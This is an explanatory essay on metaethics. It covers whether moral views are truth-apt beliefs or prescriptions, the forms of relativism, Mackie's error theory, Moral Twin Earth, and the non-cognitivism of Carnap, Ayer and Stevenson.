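# Can moral views be true or false? Beliefs, prescriptions, and how to classify mistaken moralities

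## The question and the terms it needs

The sentence "polygamy is wrong" has the same grammatical form as "polygamy is rare", which describes the world and is true or false depending on how common polygamy is. But a person who calls polygamy wrong may instead be telling people how to live, in which case the sentence works more like "do not marry more than one person". A command can be harsh or sensible, and people can obey it or ignore it, but they don't ask whether it is true.

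Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1920s about which account fits moral talk. A separate dispute, with ancient roots, is about how many moralities are correct. Societies differ over polygamy and much else, and the correct moralities could be none of theirs, exactly one, several, or all. The two disputes affect each other, most visibly when a moral outlook rests on a false factual belief or bad reasoning and people want to call it mistaken.

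Both disputes belong to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements mean and whether they can be true or false. Ethics proper studies what is right and wrong. Whether a country should legalise polygamy is an ethical question, and so is whether consequences alone decide what is right. Metaethical questions include what a person is doing when they call polygamy wrong and what, if anything, would make them correct. The encyclopedia entry *Metaethics* dates the start of systematic work on such questions to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903).

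A position in ethics does not settle a position in metaethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* gives historical evidence for this. George Berkeley, John Stuart Mill, Moore and R. M. Hare all accepted some form of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but they held radically different views about what moral judgements are. J. L. Mackie spent the opening chapter of a 1977 book arguing for scepticism about morality and the rest of it working out a utilitarian ethics. Some philosophers doubt that the separation is so clean. Matthew Kramer has argued that belief in the objectivity of ethics is itself a moral position, because most of the reasons for insisting on it are ethical ones. Even so, a person's opposition to polygamy does not tell us what metaethical view they hold.

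### Moral views and moralities

A moral view is a single judgement that someone holds, such as "polygamy is wrong". A morality is the whole set of moral views and standards that guides a person or a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes this descriptive sense, which covers codes of conduct that a society, group or individual actually accepts, from a normative sense, which refers to a code that all rational people would endorse under suitable conditions. Anyone who asks how many moralities are correct must be using the word in the descriptive sense, because there could be at most one morality in the normative sense. Relativists such as the anthropologist Edward Westermarck and the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz deny that there is any morality in the normative sense.

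The descriptive sense of "morality" still excludes things such as law, which has written rules, penalties and officials to apply them, and religion, which contains stories about the past as well as guidance. But it can include views with strange content. Someone whose upbringing has convinced them that grown men must not wear shorts holds a moral view, and an observer can call it one without thinking it has any merit.

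Some views within a morality also depend on others. *William Frankena on Relativism* (2011), an extract from an older book on ethics, separates basic ethical judgements from derivative ones. In some morality, "children should do the best they can for their parents" might be basic. "Children should take their ageing parents into their homes" would then be derivative, because it follows from the basic judgement only when combined with beliefs about what is good for old people. The distinction matters for classifying mistakes because a false belief can undermine a derivative view without affecting the basic one.

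### Being truth-apt and being true

A sentence is truth-apt if it is of a kind that can be true or false. "The cat is on the mat" is truth-apt, even when the cat is in the garden and the sentence is false. "Shut the door" and "Is the door shut?" are not truth-apt. Cognitivism is the position that moral views are beliefs and are truth-apt. An error theorist accepts cognitivism but holds that no moral view is true, because there are no moral facts for any of them to fit. For an error theorist, neither "polygamy is wrong" nor "polygamy is morally right" is true, for roughly the same reason that "the unicorn in the garden is white" is not true.

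Non-cognitivists agree that there are no moral facts, but they hold that moral views are not fundamentally beliefs about facts. Moral views therefore cannot be true or false, any more than a command or a cheer can. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, some non-cognitivists allow that moral sentences can be true in a thin sense, on which calling a sentence true merely repeats it, so "it is true that polygamy is wrong" amounts to "polygamy is wrong". They deny that moral sentences can be true in any more substantial sense, as when the truth of a claim about a cat's location depends on where the cat is.

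### Three senses of relativism

The Greek historian Herodotus told a story about the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks at his court what price would persuade them to eat the bodies of their dead fathers, as a people called the Callatiae did. They said no price would. Darius then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their fathers' bodies, as the Greeks did, and they were horrified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, Herodotus thought the story supported a poet's remark that "custom is lord of all". People have drawn at least three different conclusions from such stories and called each of them relativism.

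Descriptive relativism is a claim about what people in fact believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines it as the view that moral disagreements between societies are deep and widespread, and much more significant than the agreements. It is harder to show that a disagreement is deep than that it exists. A disagreement is fundamental if it would remain once both sides had the facts right and reasoned without error. Brandt's *Ethical Relativism* (1967) requires only that both sides agree completely about the properties of the thing they are judging. Brandt and Frankena both discuss societies in which children put their parents to death before or during old age. If people there believe that this secures the parents a better afterlife, they may well share the principle that children should do their best for their parents, and differ from other societies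 only about the afterlife. The Greeks and the Callatiae may likewise both have wanted to honour their fathers. Frankena concluded that anthropologists had produced no clear case of fundamental disagreement, since their examples all involve differences of factual belief or of concepts. Brandt was readier to accept some fundamental disagreement, along with general agreement in condemning homicide and cruelty.

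Metaethical relativism is the doctrine that there is "no single true or most justified morality" (Wong 1998, *Moral relativism*). The opposing position, that exactly one morality is correct, is called universalism. Many relativists add that moral judgements are true relative to the standards of some group, so that "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Metaethical relativism requires the standards themselves to differ, not just the circumstances in which they are applied. Universalists can accept that circumstances matter. If consequences decide what is right, and polygamy has good consequences in one society and bad ones in another, then polygamy is right in the first and wrong in the second, but the same standard settles both cases.

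Normative relativism is itself a moral view, most commonly the view that people ought to tolerate conduct they reject when it comes from a morality different from their own. Tolerating something in this sense requires disapproving of it, so someone who does not mind polygamy does not count as tolerating it. Authors use the label in several ways, so an argument about normative relativism in one book may not apply to what another book calls by that name. Wong's 1998 definition covers passing judgement on other people's practices as well as interfering with them. Brandt used the label for the thesis that an act is wrong if some person or group thinks it wrong. Harman, in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, used it to mean roughly that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands.

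None of the three entails the next. People have held diverse views about how human beings came to exist, but it does not follow that no account is correct. Likewise, when people disagree deeply about morality, one side may be right and the others may have missed the truth through ignorance, habit or self-interest. Disagreement can still be evidence, as Brandt described. Imagine two groups with exactly the same beliefs about what equality of welfare is and what results from it, one of which regards it as a basic human right while the other is indifferent. Suppose the only reasonable way to correct a moral judgement is to make people better informed and more impartial. If both groups are already as informed and impartial as one could ask, that method will probably not settle their dispute. Brandt thought this might justify a cautious step towards metaethical relativism. The argument depends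 on the premise about method, which would be rejected by a follower of Kant, who thinks that reason alone yields moral principles.

The move from metaethical to normative relativism is even weaker. If no single morality is correct, then "people ought to be tolerant" is one more moral view, which may be true by the standards of some societies and false by the standards of others. A nation of zealous conquerors could accept metaethical relativism without becoming any more tolerant. Frankena pointed out that a person can also hold that everyone ought to treat people equally while conceding that nobody can justify this to those who deny it. Wong, who defends metaethical relativism and favours tolerance, agrees that the first does not imply the second without a further premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes the principle that we should not interfere with people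 unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed.

### Four cases

Arguments about mistaken moralities are hard to assess in the abstract, and four cases help to keep them concrete.

1. A community holds that it may execute suspected witches, because their curses kill.
2. A man condemns other people for breaking promises but exempts himself in like circumstances.
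3. Two families rank duty to parents and personal freedom differently, with no evident error on either side.
4. Someone holds that honesty is required only because an oracle said so, and the oracle was in fact a fraud.

The witch case comes from the English executions that Lewis (1952) discussed in *Mere Christianity*, where he argued that we differ from the executioners over a matter of fact and not over a moral principle. The promise-breaker resembles a dishonest plumber whom *Metaethics* uses to explain Hare's theory. The plumber thinks it permissible to bill customers for needless repairs, so on Hare's theory he has to accept the same treatment from others. The two families are a small-scale version of Wong's contrast between moralities centred on relationships, which emphasise family and community, and moralities centred on rights, which emphasise individual freedom. The oracle case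 differs from the witch case in a way that will matter later, because almost everyone accepts its conclusion, that honesty is required, and the only problem is the reason given for it.

### Where the two disputes meet

Calling any of these people mistaken seems to presuppose that they could have been correct. The belief that curses kill could have been correct, and it is false on any metaethical view. The view that the community may execute the suspects can also be false if it is a belief, but if it is a kind of prescription, calling it false makes no more sense than calling "shut the door" false. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, took "killing is evil" to mean the same as "do not kill" and concluded that there can be no moral error. Later non-cognitivists such as Hare wanted moral argument to remain rational, so they need to explain what a moral mistake could be, if not a false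 belief.

Lewis argued from the same presupposition in the opposite direction. One person's idea of New York can be truer than another's only because New York exists independently of what they think. So if one set of moral ideas is truer than another, there must be a real morality for them to be true about. That conditional is plausible, but it gives no reason to accept that some moralities are truer than others. Someone who ranks moralities by another measure, such as how well they serve needs shared by people in all cultures, can prefer one to another without accepting Lewis's conclusion.

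What moral sentences mean can determine how many conflicting moral views are correct. Suppose, as in Brandt's example, that "this act is right" means that the act will contribute at least as much to happiness as anything else one might do. Then whenever two people disagree about whether an act is right, exactly one of them is correct, so metaethical relativism is false. If moral sentences only express attitudes, as non-cognitivists hold, nobody is correct in that way. Brandt counted this view as a variety of metaethical relativism. Today the two are usually distinguished, because relativists hold that moral views can be true in a relative sense, while non-cognitivists generally deny that they are true in any substantial sense. The same philosopher can therefore be a relativist by Brandt's definition and an opponent of relativism by the current one.

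All theorists can agree, as Tersman (2022) observes, that people disagree morally when they have opposing moral convictions, but they dispute what makes convictions opposing. On a non-cognitivist account, the two families' convictions may clash as two plans for the same afternoon do, and neither family need have missed any fact. On a cognitivist account, the families have inconsistent beliefs if each means its ranking to hold for everyone. Unless moral truth varies from family to family, at least one of them is then mistaken, even though nobody can say what the mistake is.

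## Moral views as beliefs that are true or false

Cognitivism makes two claims, one about meaning and one about states of mind. The first is that a moral sentence attributes a property, such as wrongness, to something, and is true or false depending on whether the thing has that property. The second is that a person who accepts the sentence has a belief, and that people who say it sincerely typically express that belief. Most philosophers accept both claims or reject both, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some accept only one. For example, someone could think that ordinary moral talk works like an actor's line "the king is dead", which can be true or false although the actor expresses no belief by speaking it. Cognitivists can also allow that moral sentences express feelings, since a sentence like "It is ten o'clock already" can express impatience and still be true or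 false.

### The case from how people talk

The main argument for cognitivism starts from ordinary moral talk.

1. Moral sentences have the grammar of statements.
2. People treat moral views as they treat beliefs. They argue about them, doubt them, and say that they used to be mistaken.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that moral sentences are truth-apt and moral views are beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that speakers can put a moral sentence wherever they can put "the cat is brown". They can place it after "if", turn it into a question, use it as a premise, report that Mary believes it, and call it true. None of this works with a command. "Mary believes that shut the door", for example, is ungrammatical. So anyone who thinks that "stealing is wrong" amounts to "Stealing!" in a disapproving tone has to explain why it behaves grammatically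 like a statement.

The evidence from practice is more mixed. People give reasons for their moral views, and they can wonder for years whether eating meat is wrong, much as they might wonder whether a medicine works. But many people who would take a geologist's word about plate tectonics would feel uneasy adopting a moral view only because a moral expert held it. Non-cognitivists take this as a sign that moral views are attitudes. Cognitivists can answer that people disagree about who the moral experts are, which would be a good reason for caution even if there were moral facts.

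Perhaps the most persuasive evidence that moral views can be true or false is the way people talk about their past mistakes. Someone who used to approve of slavery and now condemns it will usually say "I was wrong", whereas someone who has stopped liking sweet wine does not think they were wrong to like it. The argument is that people call past moral views mistaken, that a mistaken view is a false one, and that moral views can therefore be true or false. The step from "mistaken" to "false" is weak, because people also call a chess move or a marriage a mistake, and neither is false. A chess move is a mistake because it fails at what the player was trying to do. How much the argument proves depends on whether non-cognitivists can find a comparable failing in moral views.

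Even if the case for treating moral views as beliefs succeeds, it shows only that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts. It doesn't show that any of those claims are true, since people can try to state facts and be wrong, as astrologers are.

### What would make "slavery is wrong" true

Non-naturalist realists hold that wrongness is a real property that does not reduce to anything the sciences describe. G. E. Moore gave this position its classic form. He argued that for any natural property, such as pleasantness, people can sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property. Later defenders include Russ Shafer-Landau, David Enoch and Derek Parfit. On their view, the misery of enslaved people helps to explain why slavery is wrong, but its wrongness is a further fact. That further fact makes "Slavery is wrong" true,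 and the sentence would still be true if everyone approved of slavery. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares agreement about right and wrong with agreement about a bomb, which people cannot make safe by agreeing that it is. For a non-naturalist, someone who thinks slavery is permissible is mistaken about a fact, and even careful and honest thinkers can make such mistakes.

If the wrongness of slavery is a fact that science cannot detect, we need some other reason to believe in it. Enoch offers one in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, modeled on an argument from the philosophy of mathematics. Some philosophers believe in numbers because physics requires them. Enoch argues that deliberation requires normative truths, meaning truths about what people ought to do or have reason to do. A man deciding whether to free the people he owns is trying to find the right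 answer, and he could not make sense of what he was doing if he thought there was none. One objection is that a supposition can be unavoidable and still false. Enoch replies that explanation is in the same position, since we believe in electrons because our best explanations need them, and explaining things is also a project we cannot give up.

Naturalist realists, such as Richard Boyd, Peter Railton and David Brink, think that moral facts are natural facts. Boyd takes moral goodness to be a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, which tend to occur together and promote each other. On this view, "slavery is wrong" is true because of what slavery does to people, and historians, psychologists and economists can supply evidence about that. A person can be wrong about slavery by having false beliefs about its effects, for example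 that enslaved people were content, or by knowing the effects but misjudging their importance, perhaps because he profits from the trade. Naturalists do not have to claim that any of this follows from the meaning of "wrong", just as nobody could have discovered that water is H2O by reflecting on the word "water".

Subjectivists also think that "slavery is wrong" states a fact, but they take the fact to be about somebody's attitudes. In the simplest version, the sentence means "I disapprove of slavery" and is true whenever the speaker disapproves. This is a form of cognitivism, because saying that one disapproves states something, while booing only shows disapproval. The view leaves almost no room for moral mistakes. A slave trader who approves of slavery speaks the truth when he says that it is not wrong, and so does the abolitionist who seems to contradict him. The trader could be mistaken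 only by misreading his own feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no professional philosopher endorses a view this crude.

More careful versions appeal to the attitudes of an improved judge. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that moral properties are tendencies to produce certain reactions in an ideal observer, who is omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate. The slave trader is then mistaken if such an observer would disapprove of slavery, even if he sincerely approves of it. But it is hard to explain why he should care. Other imaginary audiences would approve of his trade, and calling one audience's reaction "wrongness" gives him no reason to heed it. The theory could appeal instead to how the trader himself would react if fully informed, which he could more easily care about. But a fully informed trader and a fully informed abolitionist might still react differently,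 and slavery would then be wrong relative to one and not the other.

### Error theory

Error theorists accept the argument from how people talk but deny that anything has properties such as wrongness. So on their theory, every moral view is truth-apt and none is correct.

If "slavery is wrong" is false, as error theorists hold, then "slavery is not wrong" seems to be true, and that looks like a repellent moral view. Error theorists answer that "not wrong" suggests "permissible" only in ordinary conversation, where nobody is questioning whether moral properties exist. Strictly, the sentence only denies that slavery has the property of being wrong, just as "my dog is not a unicorn" only denies that my dog is a unicorn. Error theorists also deny that slavery is permissible, since permissibility would be another moral property. Their thesis therefore covers only claims that attribute a moral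 property to something. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism* limits it to claims that are "atomic and positive".

Some error theorists also prefer to call moral views untrue, because "false" may be too specific. Elizabeth Anscombe and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that some moral concepts made sense within a religious framework that many people have since abandoned. If what remains is too confused to describe anything, "slavery is wrong" might be neither true nor false. Non-cognitivists also think that moral sentences lack truth values, but their reason is that people do not use them to make assertions. These error theorists think that people do make assertions with them and that the assertions fail.

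If error theory is right, the community that executes suspected witches would come no closer to moral truth by giving up its belief in curses, because the view that its members ought not to kill innocent people is also untrue. An error theorist who wants to rank moralities therefore needs a measure other than truth. J. L. Mackie, who coined the term "error theory" in 1977, offered the benefits of social cooperation that morality secures. Crispin Wright objected that if some moral claims meet this standard and others do not, we could call the ones that meet it true, which makes the charge of universal error look gratuitous. An error theorist can reply that people's moral claims are not about meeting this standard. A society might secure cooperation very well by means of slavery, and a person who calls its slavery wrong is not denying that.

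### Mackie's argument from disagreement

Scholars disagree about how far the position Mackie argued for in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* went. According to *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, he denied the existence of objective values but was not any kind of moral nihilist. His arguments have shaped the debate whichever reading is correct.

A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) reduces Mackie's argument from moral disagreement to two premises: that there is a great deal of moral disagreement, and that the best explanation of it is that there are no objective moral facts. Mackie's example was monogamy, which one culture approves of and another does not. A realist has to suppose that one of the cultures has better access to the facts about marriage. Mackie found it much more plausible that monogamy developed in one place for ordinary historical reasons, and that people's moral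 views grew out of the way they already lived.

Disagreement alone proves nothing, so the argument depends on the second premise. Realists have offered rival explanations. Some say that most moral disagreement is about facts, as in the witch case. Others accept that some disagreement is fundamental and attribute it to emotion and self-interest, which moral questions tend to stir up. Still others suspect that the parties are talking past each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, substantially revised July 2026) describes realists as often combining all three explanations.

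Realists can explain some moral mistakes better than others. Slaveholders had an obvious financial interest in approving of slavery, which gives realists a good explanation of why they got it wrong. It is harder to find a bias that would make a whole culture miss the truth about monogamy, and upbringing explains both sides' views equally well. But the argument from disagreement is limited, because even well-informed philosophers persistently disagree about error theory itself, and error theorists do not conclude that there is no fact about whether their theory is true.

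The argument also does not lead to error theory in particular, because differences in upbringing explain moral disagreement just as well if moral views are attitudes. Mackie needed the case for cognitivism to rule out the view that they are attitudes.

### Mackie's argument from strangeness

Mackie called his other argument the argument from queerness, meaning strangeness. Suppose a slave trader wants nothing that he could get by giving up the trade. If slavery is wrong, he still ought to give it up. Advice such as "go to bed now" normally stops applying to someone who has no wish to sleep well, but "don't murder children" still applies to someone who enjoys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* says he thought that human institutions, such as chess and promising, can make it legitimate to talk of reasons that do not depend on a person's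 desires. But people who call slavery wrong mean that it is wrong whatever the institutions are, even in a slave society whose institutions permit it. Mackie thought that nothing in the world could correspond to a requirement like that.

The argument therefore has a conceptual step, that moral views commit people to such requirements, and a factual step, that no such requirements exist. Strangeness alone would not support the factual step, because black holes are strange too. *The Argument from Queerness* appeals to economy, on the grounds that physicists need black holes to explain what they observe, while a scientific account of the world does not need objective values.

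Some readers take Mackie's complaint to be that moral facts would have to move anyone who recognised them, as Plato thought knowledge of the good draws people towards it. One realist reply is that a tie to motivation does not make a fact mysterious. A person who sincerely says that an experience will be painful normally has some motive to avoid it, yet the claim is an ordinary one that can be true. This is a good reply to that reading of Mackie. It is weaker against the reading on which moral facts would have to give the trader a reason to act whatever he wants, which fits more of what Mackie wrote.

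One reply to the stronger reading is that non-moral reasons are equally strange. If there is plenty of evidence that curses do not kill, then the witch-hunter has a reason to believe it, whether he wants to or not. Error theorists who offer evidence for error theory seem to rely on reasons of this kind, so an argument that ruled out moral reasons for being strange would undermine itself. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument. Its success depends on how similar moral reasons are to reasons for belief. Perhaps reasons for belief depend on the aim of having true beliefs, in which case they are no stranger than advice about going to bed. Or perhaps some reasons are independent of our aims but only require people to be consistent, so a consistent slave trader would not have broken any requirement.

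Other realists reject the conceptual step. They agree that requirements written into the universe would be strange, but deny that people who call slavery wrong are committed to them. A drawback of this view is that someone could say "yes, slavery is wrong, but I have no reason to avoid it" without any confusion. David Lewis (not C. S. Lewis) thought this dispute might have no deep answer. He wrote that Mackie is right strictly speaking, because genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition. Loosely speaking, something else may deserve the name imperfectly, and the choice between speaking strictly and loosely is mostly a matter of temperament. If Lewis is right, a realist and an error theorist could agree about everything in the world and differ only about what it takes for the word "wrong" to apply.

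The rest of the argument concerns how moral facts relate to natural ones and how anyone could know about them. If two plantations are alike in every natural respect, one cannot be wrong if the other is not. If wrongness is a further property, something should explain why it follows the natural facts so strictly. Horgan and Timmons (1992) pressed this demand in *Troubles on moral twin earth*. They accepted that other properties also depend on underlying facts, as mental states depend on physical ones, but argued that philosophers can explain the dependence in the mental case. Mackie thought that people would need a special faculty to detect moral facts. Realists reply that people grasp elementary truths of logic without one, though those truths do not cause anything either.

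Evolution makes it harder to explain how we could know moral facts. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has shaped our moral views, favouring those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If there are moral facts that do not depend on us, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our views matched them. Enoch replies that it would be no coincidence if the things selection favoured, such as cooperation and social bonds, are in fact valuable. But this reply assumes a view about what is valuable, and Street's argument was meant to cast doubt on all such views. The realist can respond that we cannot defend the methods of any subject without using them.

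### Moral Twin Earth

Naturalists escape much of this because they do not posit any further property. But they have to explain how the word "good" comes to refer to one natural property and not another. Boyd's explanation follows Hilary Putnam's account of words such as "water". Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the lakes and taps contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. People there also call it "water", but it seems clear that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, because a word of this kind refers to whatever is causally connected in the right way to people's use of it. Boyd thought that "good" gets its reference from such causal links too.

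Horgan and Timmons tested this with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. People there use "good" and "right" as we do, to evaluate actions and to decide what to do, and they care about being good. Suppose our use of "good" responds to whether an action maximises happiness, and theirs to whether a person could will everyone to act on the same principle. By the causal theory, the two words refer to different properties. Now suppose one of us calls it good to kill an innocent person to save many others, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says it is not good. If the words refer to different properties, both speakers can be right, and they don't disagree, just as two people don't disagree if one uses "bank" for a riverside and the other for a place to keep money. But it seems obvious that they do disagree. Horgan and Timmons concluded that the causal theory does not hold for "good" as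 it does for "water".

This affects how many moralities are correct as well as what a word means. If the causal theory allowed each community's claims to be true of its own property, naturalist realism would imply that there are two correct moralities, where realists expected one.

One realist reply, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), is that the story leaves out too much, and that the sense of disagreement fades once the details are filled in. Some realists accept that the two speakers do not disagree and say that the intuition that they do is unreliable, a response that *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* rejects. In a third reply, *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen (2018) argues that critics overlooked part of Boyd's theory. For Boyd, the causal link that fixes what "good" refers to must also tend to make people's beliefs about goodness more accurate over time,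 except where something such as bias interferes.

Väyrynen then considers what happens as the two communities go on reasoning. If their views converge, Boyd's theory implies that they were probably talking about the same property, so the case poses no problem for the theory. Boyd thought this was true of past disputes over slavery, in which defenders and opponents were talking about the same thing but bias distorted the defenders' beliefs about it. If the communities never converge, even without bias, then at most one of them is approaching the truth about goodness, so something else must differ between them. Perhaps "good" plays a different role in their lives, or one community began with far more false beliefs, or one uses much less reliable methods of reasoning. Väyrynen argues that adding any of these differences makes it unclear whether the communities are talking about the same thing,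 and the objection depends on its being clear that they are.

The reply works if Boyd's condition on reference is correct, which Väyrynen does not claim to have settled. It also depends heavily on the intuition becoming unclear. A reader who still thinks that two communities that never converge could be disagreeing about what is good will think the problem remains. The reply does establish that Horgan and Timmons cannot just describe the communities as alike in every relevant respect except for the property that guides their use of "good".

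### Recent work

Non-naturalist realism, which many philosophers once regarded as outdated, has regained support. Sepielli, reviewing Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), suggested that broadly non-naturalist realism might already be the majority position among normative theorists. Stephen Ingram's *Robust Realism in Ethics* (2023) and Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's *The Moral Universe* (2024) are more recent book-length defences. In *Standing up for Supervenience* (2023), the error theorist Bart Streumer discusses a principle that critics of non-naturalism often rely on, that things cannot differ morally without differing in some other way.

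Realists and anti-realists still disagree about who has the burden of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's revised entry on realism concludes that people generally regard moral claims as attempts to report facts, so anti-realists have to show that this is a mistake. Its entry on anti-realism expresses more doubt that ordinary people have a definite view about objectivity, and adds that finding a view natural is weak evidence for it. For example, many people expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving, but physicists don't count that as evidence against Newton's laws.

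Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) tries to make realism less extravagant. Williamson holds that moral talk often expresses truths that do not depend on our minds, that we know many of them, and that it takes very little for properties such as wrongness to exist. If so, Mackie had little reason to find such properties strange. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) grants all this for the sake of argument but objects that it is not enough. The slave trader could know that his trade has the property of wrongness, as he might know that it is illegal in France, and still have to decide whether to give it up. Clarke-Doane suggests that knowing what we ought to do may be neither necessary nor sufficient for settling what to do.

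## Moral views as prescriptions or expressions of attitude

A slave trader who knows every fact about his trade still has to decide whether to give it up. Non-cognitivists think that calling slavery wrong is part of making that decision, not part of knowing the facts. Early non-cognitivists compared moral views to commands and cries of disapproval. R. M. Hare later compared them to principles that a speaker lays down for everyone, including himself, a view that leaves more room for moral criticism.

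### Carnap's disguised commands

Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who held that a sentence has factual meaning only if logic settles it or experience could test it. "Killing is evil" seemed to them to meet neither condition, since its denial is not a contradiction and no observation would refute it. Carnap concluded that the sentence is really the command "do not kill" in a misleading grammatical form, so there is no moral knowledge or moral error. On this view, the community that executes suspected witches is mistaken about whether curses kill, but its order to execute them, however horrible, is not a further mistake.

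Carnap's analysis fits some moral talk badly. Someone who says that Brutus was wrong to kill Caesar is not giving Brutus an order, and the listeners may never face a similar choice. Carnap could answer that the sentence forbids everyone to do that kind of thing. But then the sentence is a general principle rather than a simple command, and so closer to what Hare had in mind.

Carnap's mature position was more careful. According to *Carnap's Noncognitivism* (2024), he came to treat a value statement as expressing a lasting wish, which a person should adopt only after considering the relevant facts. She should ask whether she still has the attitude once she knows its consequences and what else it logically commits her to. These checks can expose a hasty attitude, but Carnap thought it logically possible for two people to share every belief, reason impeccably and still favour different things.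 He considered it an empirical question whether everyone's impartial feelings coincide. His grandfather, the educator Friedrich Wilhelm Dörpfeld, had also based morality on impartial feeling, but he expected everyone's impartial feelings to coincide because they came from God.

Non-cognitivism also does not favour any particular politics. Carnap's friend, the sociologist Hans Freyer, also thought that moral judgements rest on feeling, and he combined this view with fascism and the cult of a leader. Carnap wanted people to expose their feelings to facts and logic first. By his own account, that demand is itself a value, so he could recommend it to Freyer but not prove it.

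### Expressing a feeling and reporting it

A. J. Ayer gave the best-known early statement of emotivism, the view that moral sentences express and arouse feelings, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the other person stole the money, and that the word "wrongly" adds what a tone of horror would.

This view is easy to confuse with subjectivism, on which "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". Ayer explained the difference with the example of boredom. A man who says "I am bored" makes a statement about himself, which is false if he is not bored. He can also show boredom through his tone and gestures, for instance by yawning, and even a fake yawn is not a false statement. Ayer thought that moral words express feelings in the way a yawn does. Suppose Anna says that tolerance is a virtue,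 and Ben replies, "You don't approve of it." Ben has contradicted her if subjectivism is right, but not if Ayer is, because on Ayer's view she made no statement about her feelings. He may still have accused her of insincerity.

Ayer rejected subjectivism because a man can admit, without contradicting himself, that he sometimes approves of what is bad. This would be a contradiction if "bad" meant "disapproved of by me". A subjectivist must also accept that the slave trader speaks the truth when he calls his trade permissible. Ayer could instead say that the trader's view is neither true nor false, but he had to say the same of the abolitionist's.

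Moore had an argument that seemed to threaten both theories. If one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, they appear to disagree. But if each is only reporting his feelings, both reports can be true, and if each is only expressing them, there is nothing to contradict. Ayer accepted this consequence and denied that people ever really dispute questions of value. When they seem to, he thought, they are arguing about the facts of the case, such as the agent's motive, or about whether an action falls under a principle that both sides accept. On his view, if they agree on all of that and still differ, they have no arguments left and resort to abuse. Each side says that the other has a distorted moral sense, which only means that the other has different values. Ayer challenged his readers to construct a single moral argument that did not reduce to a question of logic or fact.

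This describes many quarrels well, but Ayer's reasons for it depended heavily on the Vienna Circle's test of meaning. Critics objected that the test is neither a truth of logic nor something experience could confirm. In 1979 Ayer said the most important defect of his book was that "nearly all of it was false", which *Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (2010) considers too harsh. Emotivism can survive without the test, though, because other arguments support it.

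### Disagreement in attitude

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson started from how people use moral words and set three requirements for any account of "good". People must be able to disagree about what is good. Goodness must have a kind of "magnetism", so that a person who recognises something as good becomes more inclined to favour it. And the scientific method alone must not be able to settle what is good.

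Thomas Hobbes's definition of "good" as "desired by me" makes disagreement about what is good impossible. David Hume's definition, which Stevenson summarised as "approved by most people", lacks magnetism, because a man can see that most people approve of something and feel no pull towards it. It also implies that a vote could prove a moral judgement. Stevenson thought that all such definitions wrongly treat moral judgements as descriptions of people's attitudes, when their main use is to change those attitudes. He likened the difference to describing a desert versus irrigating it. If a munitions maker said that war is good and meant only that he approved of it, people would believe him at once and he would have no reason to insist.

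Stevenson's answer to Moore was that two people can disagree without contradicting each other. One wants to go to the cinema and the other to a symphony concert, and each wants to change the other's preference. One mentions that Garbo is showing, and the other that Toscanini is conducting. Either fact might settle the matter, but the disagreement is about what to do. Stevenson called this disagreement in interest, and philosophers now usually call it disagreement in attitude. It often rests on disagreement in belief, so evidence can often resolve it. But Stevenson also imagined a sympathetic man and a cold one arguing about a public dole, a payment to the unemployed. They might agree about all its consequences, and the sympathetic man might still call it good and the cold one bad. No rational method would then settle the dispute, but the sympathetic man could describe the sufferings of the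 poor so movingly that the cold one's attitude changed.

This improves on Ayer, who had to say that the men arguing about thrift were not really disputing about value. But Stevenson's definition is too narrow. A modern reader disagrees with Aristotle about slavery, even though Aristotle had no wish to change the reader's mind. An emotivist could drop the condition about wanting to change the other person's mind and say that two attitudes are opposed when they cannot both be satisfied.

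A more serious difficulty is that Stevenson's account has no obvious way to distinguish a good moral argument from effective propaganda. For Stevenson, a reason supports a moral judgement by helping to bring the hearer round, so if a vivid picture of the neighbours' disapproval would work better than the evidence, the speaker may use that. Hare traced the problem to a confusion between what people do in saying something and what they do by saying it. A sergeant who says "shut the door" has told the recruit to shut it, whether or not the recruit obeys. Likewise, telling a man that he ought not to steal is different from getting him to disapprove of stealing. Attempts to influence people succeed or fail, but we can also ask whether what a speaker tells people to do is well informed and consistent with the rest of what he tells them.

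### Arguments for the attitude view

Stevenson accepted the premise of Moore's open question argument, that people can sensibly ask whether a thing is good whatever natural properties it has, but he explained it without a non-natural property. On his account, someone who asks whether a thing is good is asking for influence, and no list of facts makes that request pointless. He also turned the argument against Moore's own view, since a person could learn that generosity had a special non-natural property and still wonder whether to favour generosity.

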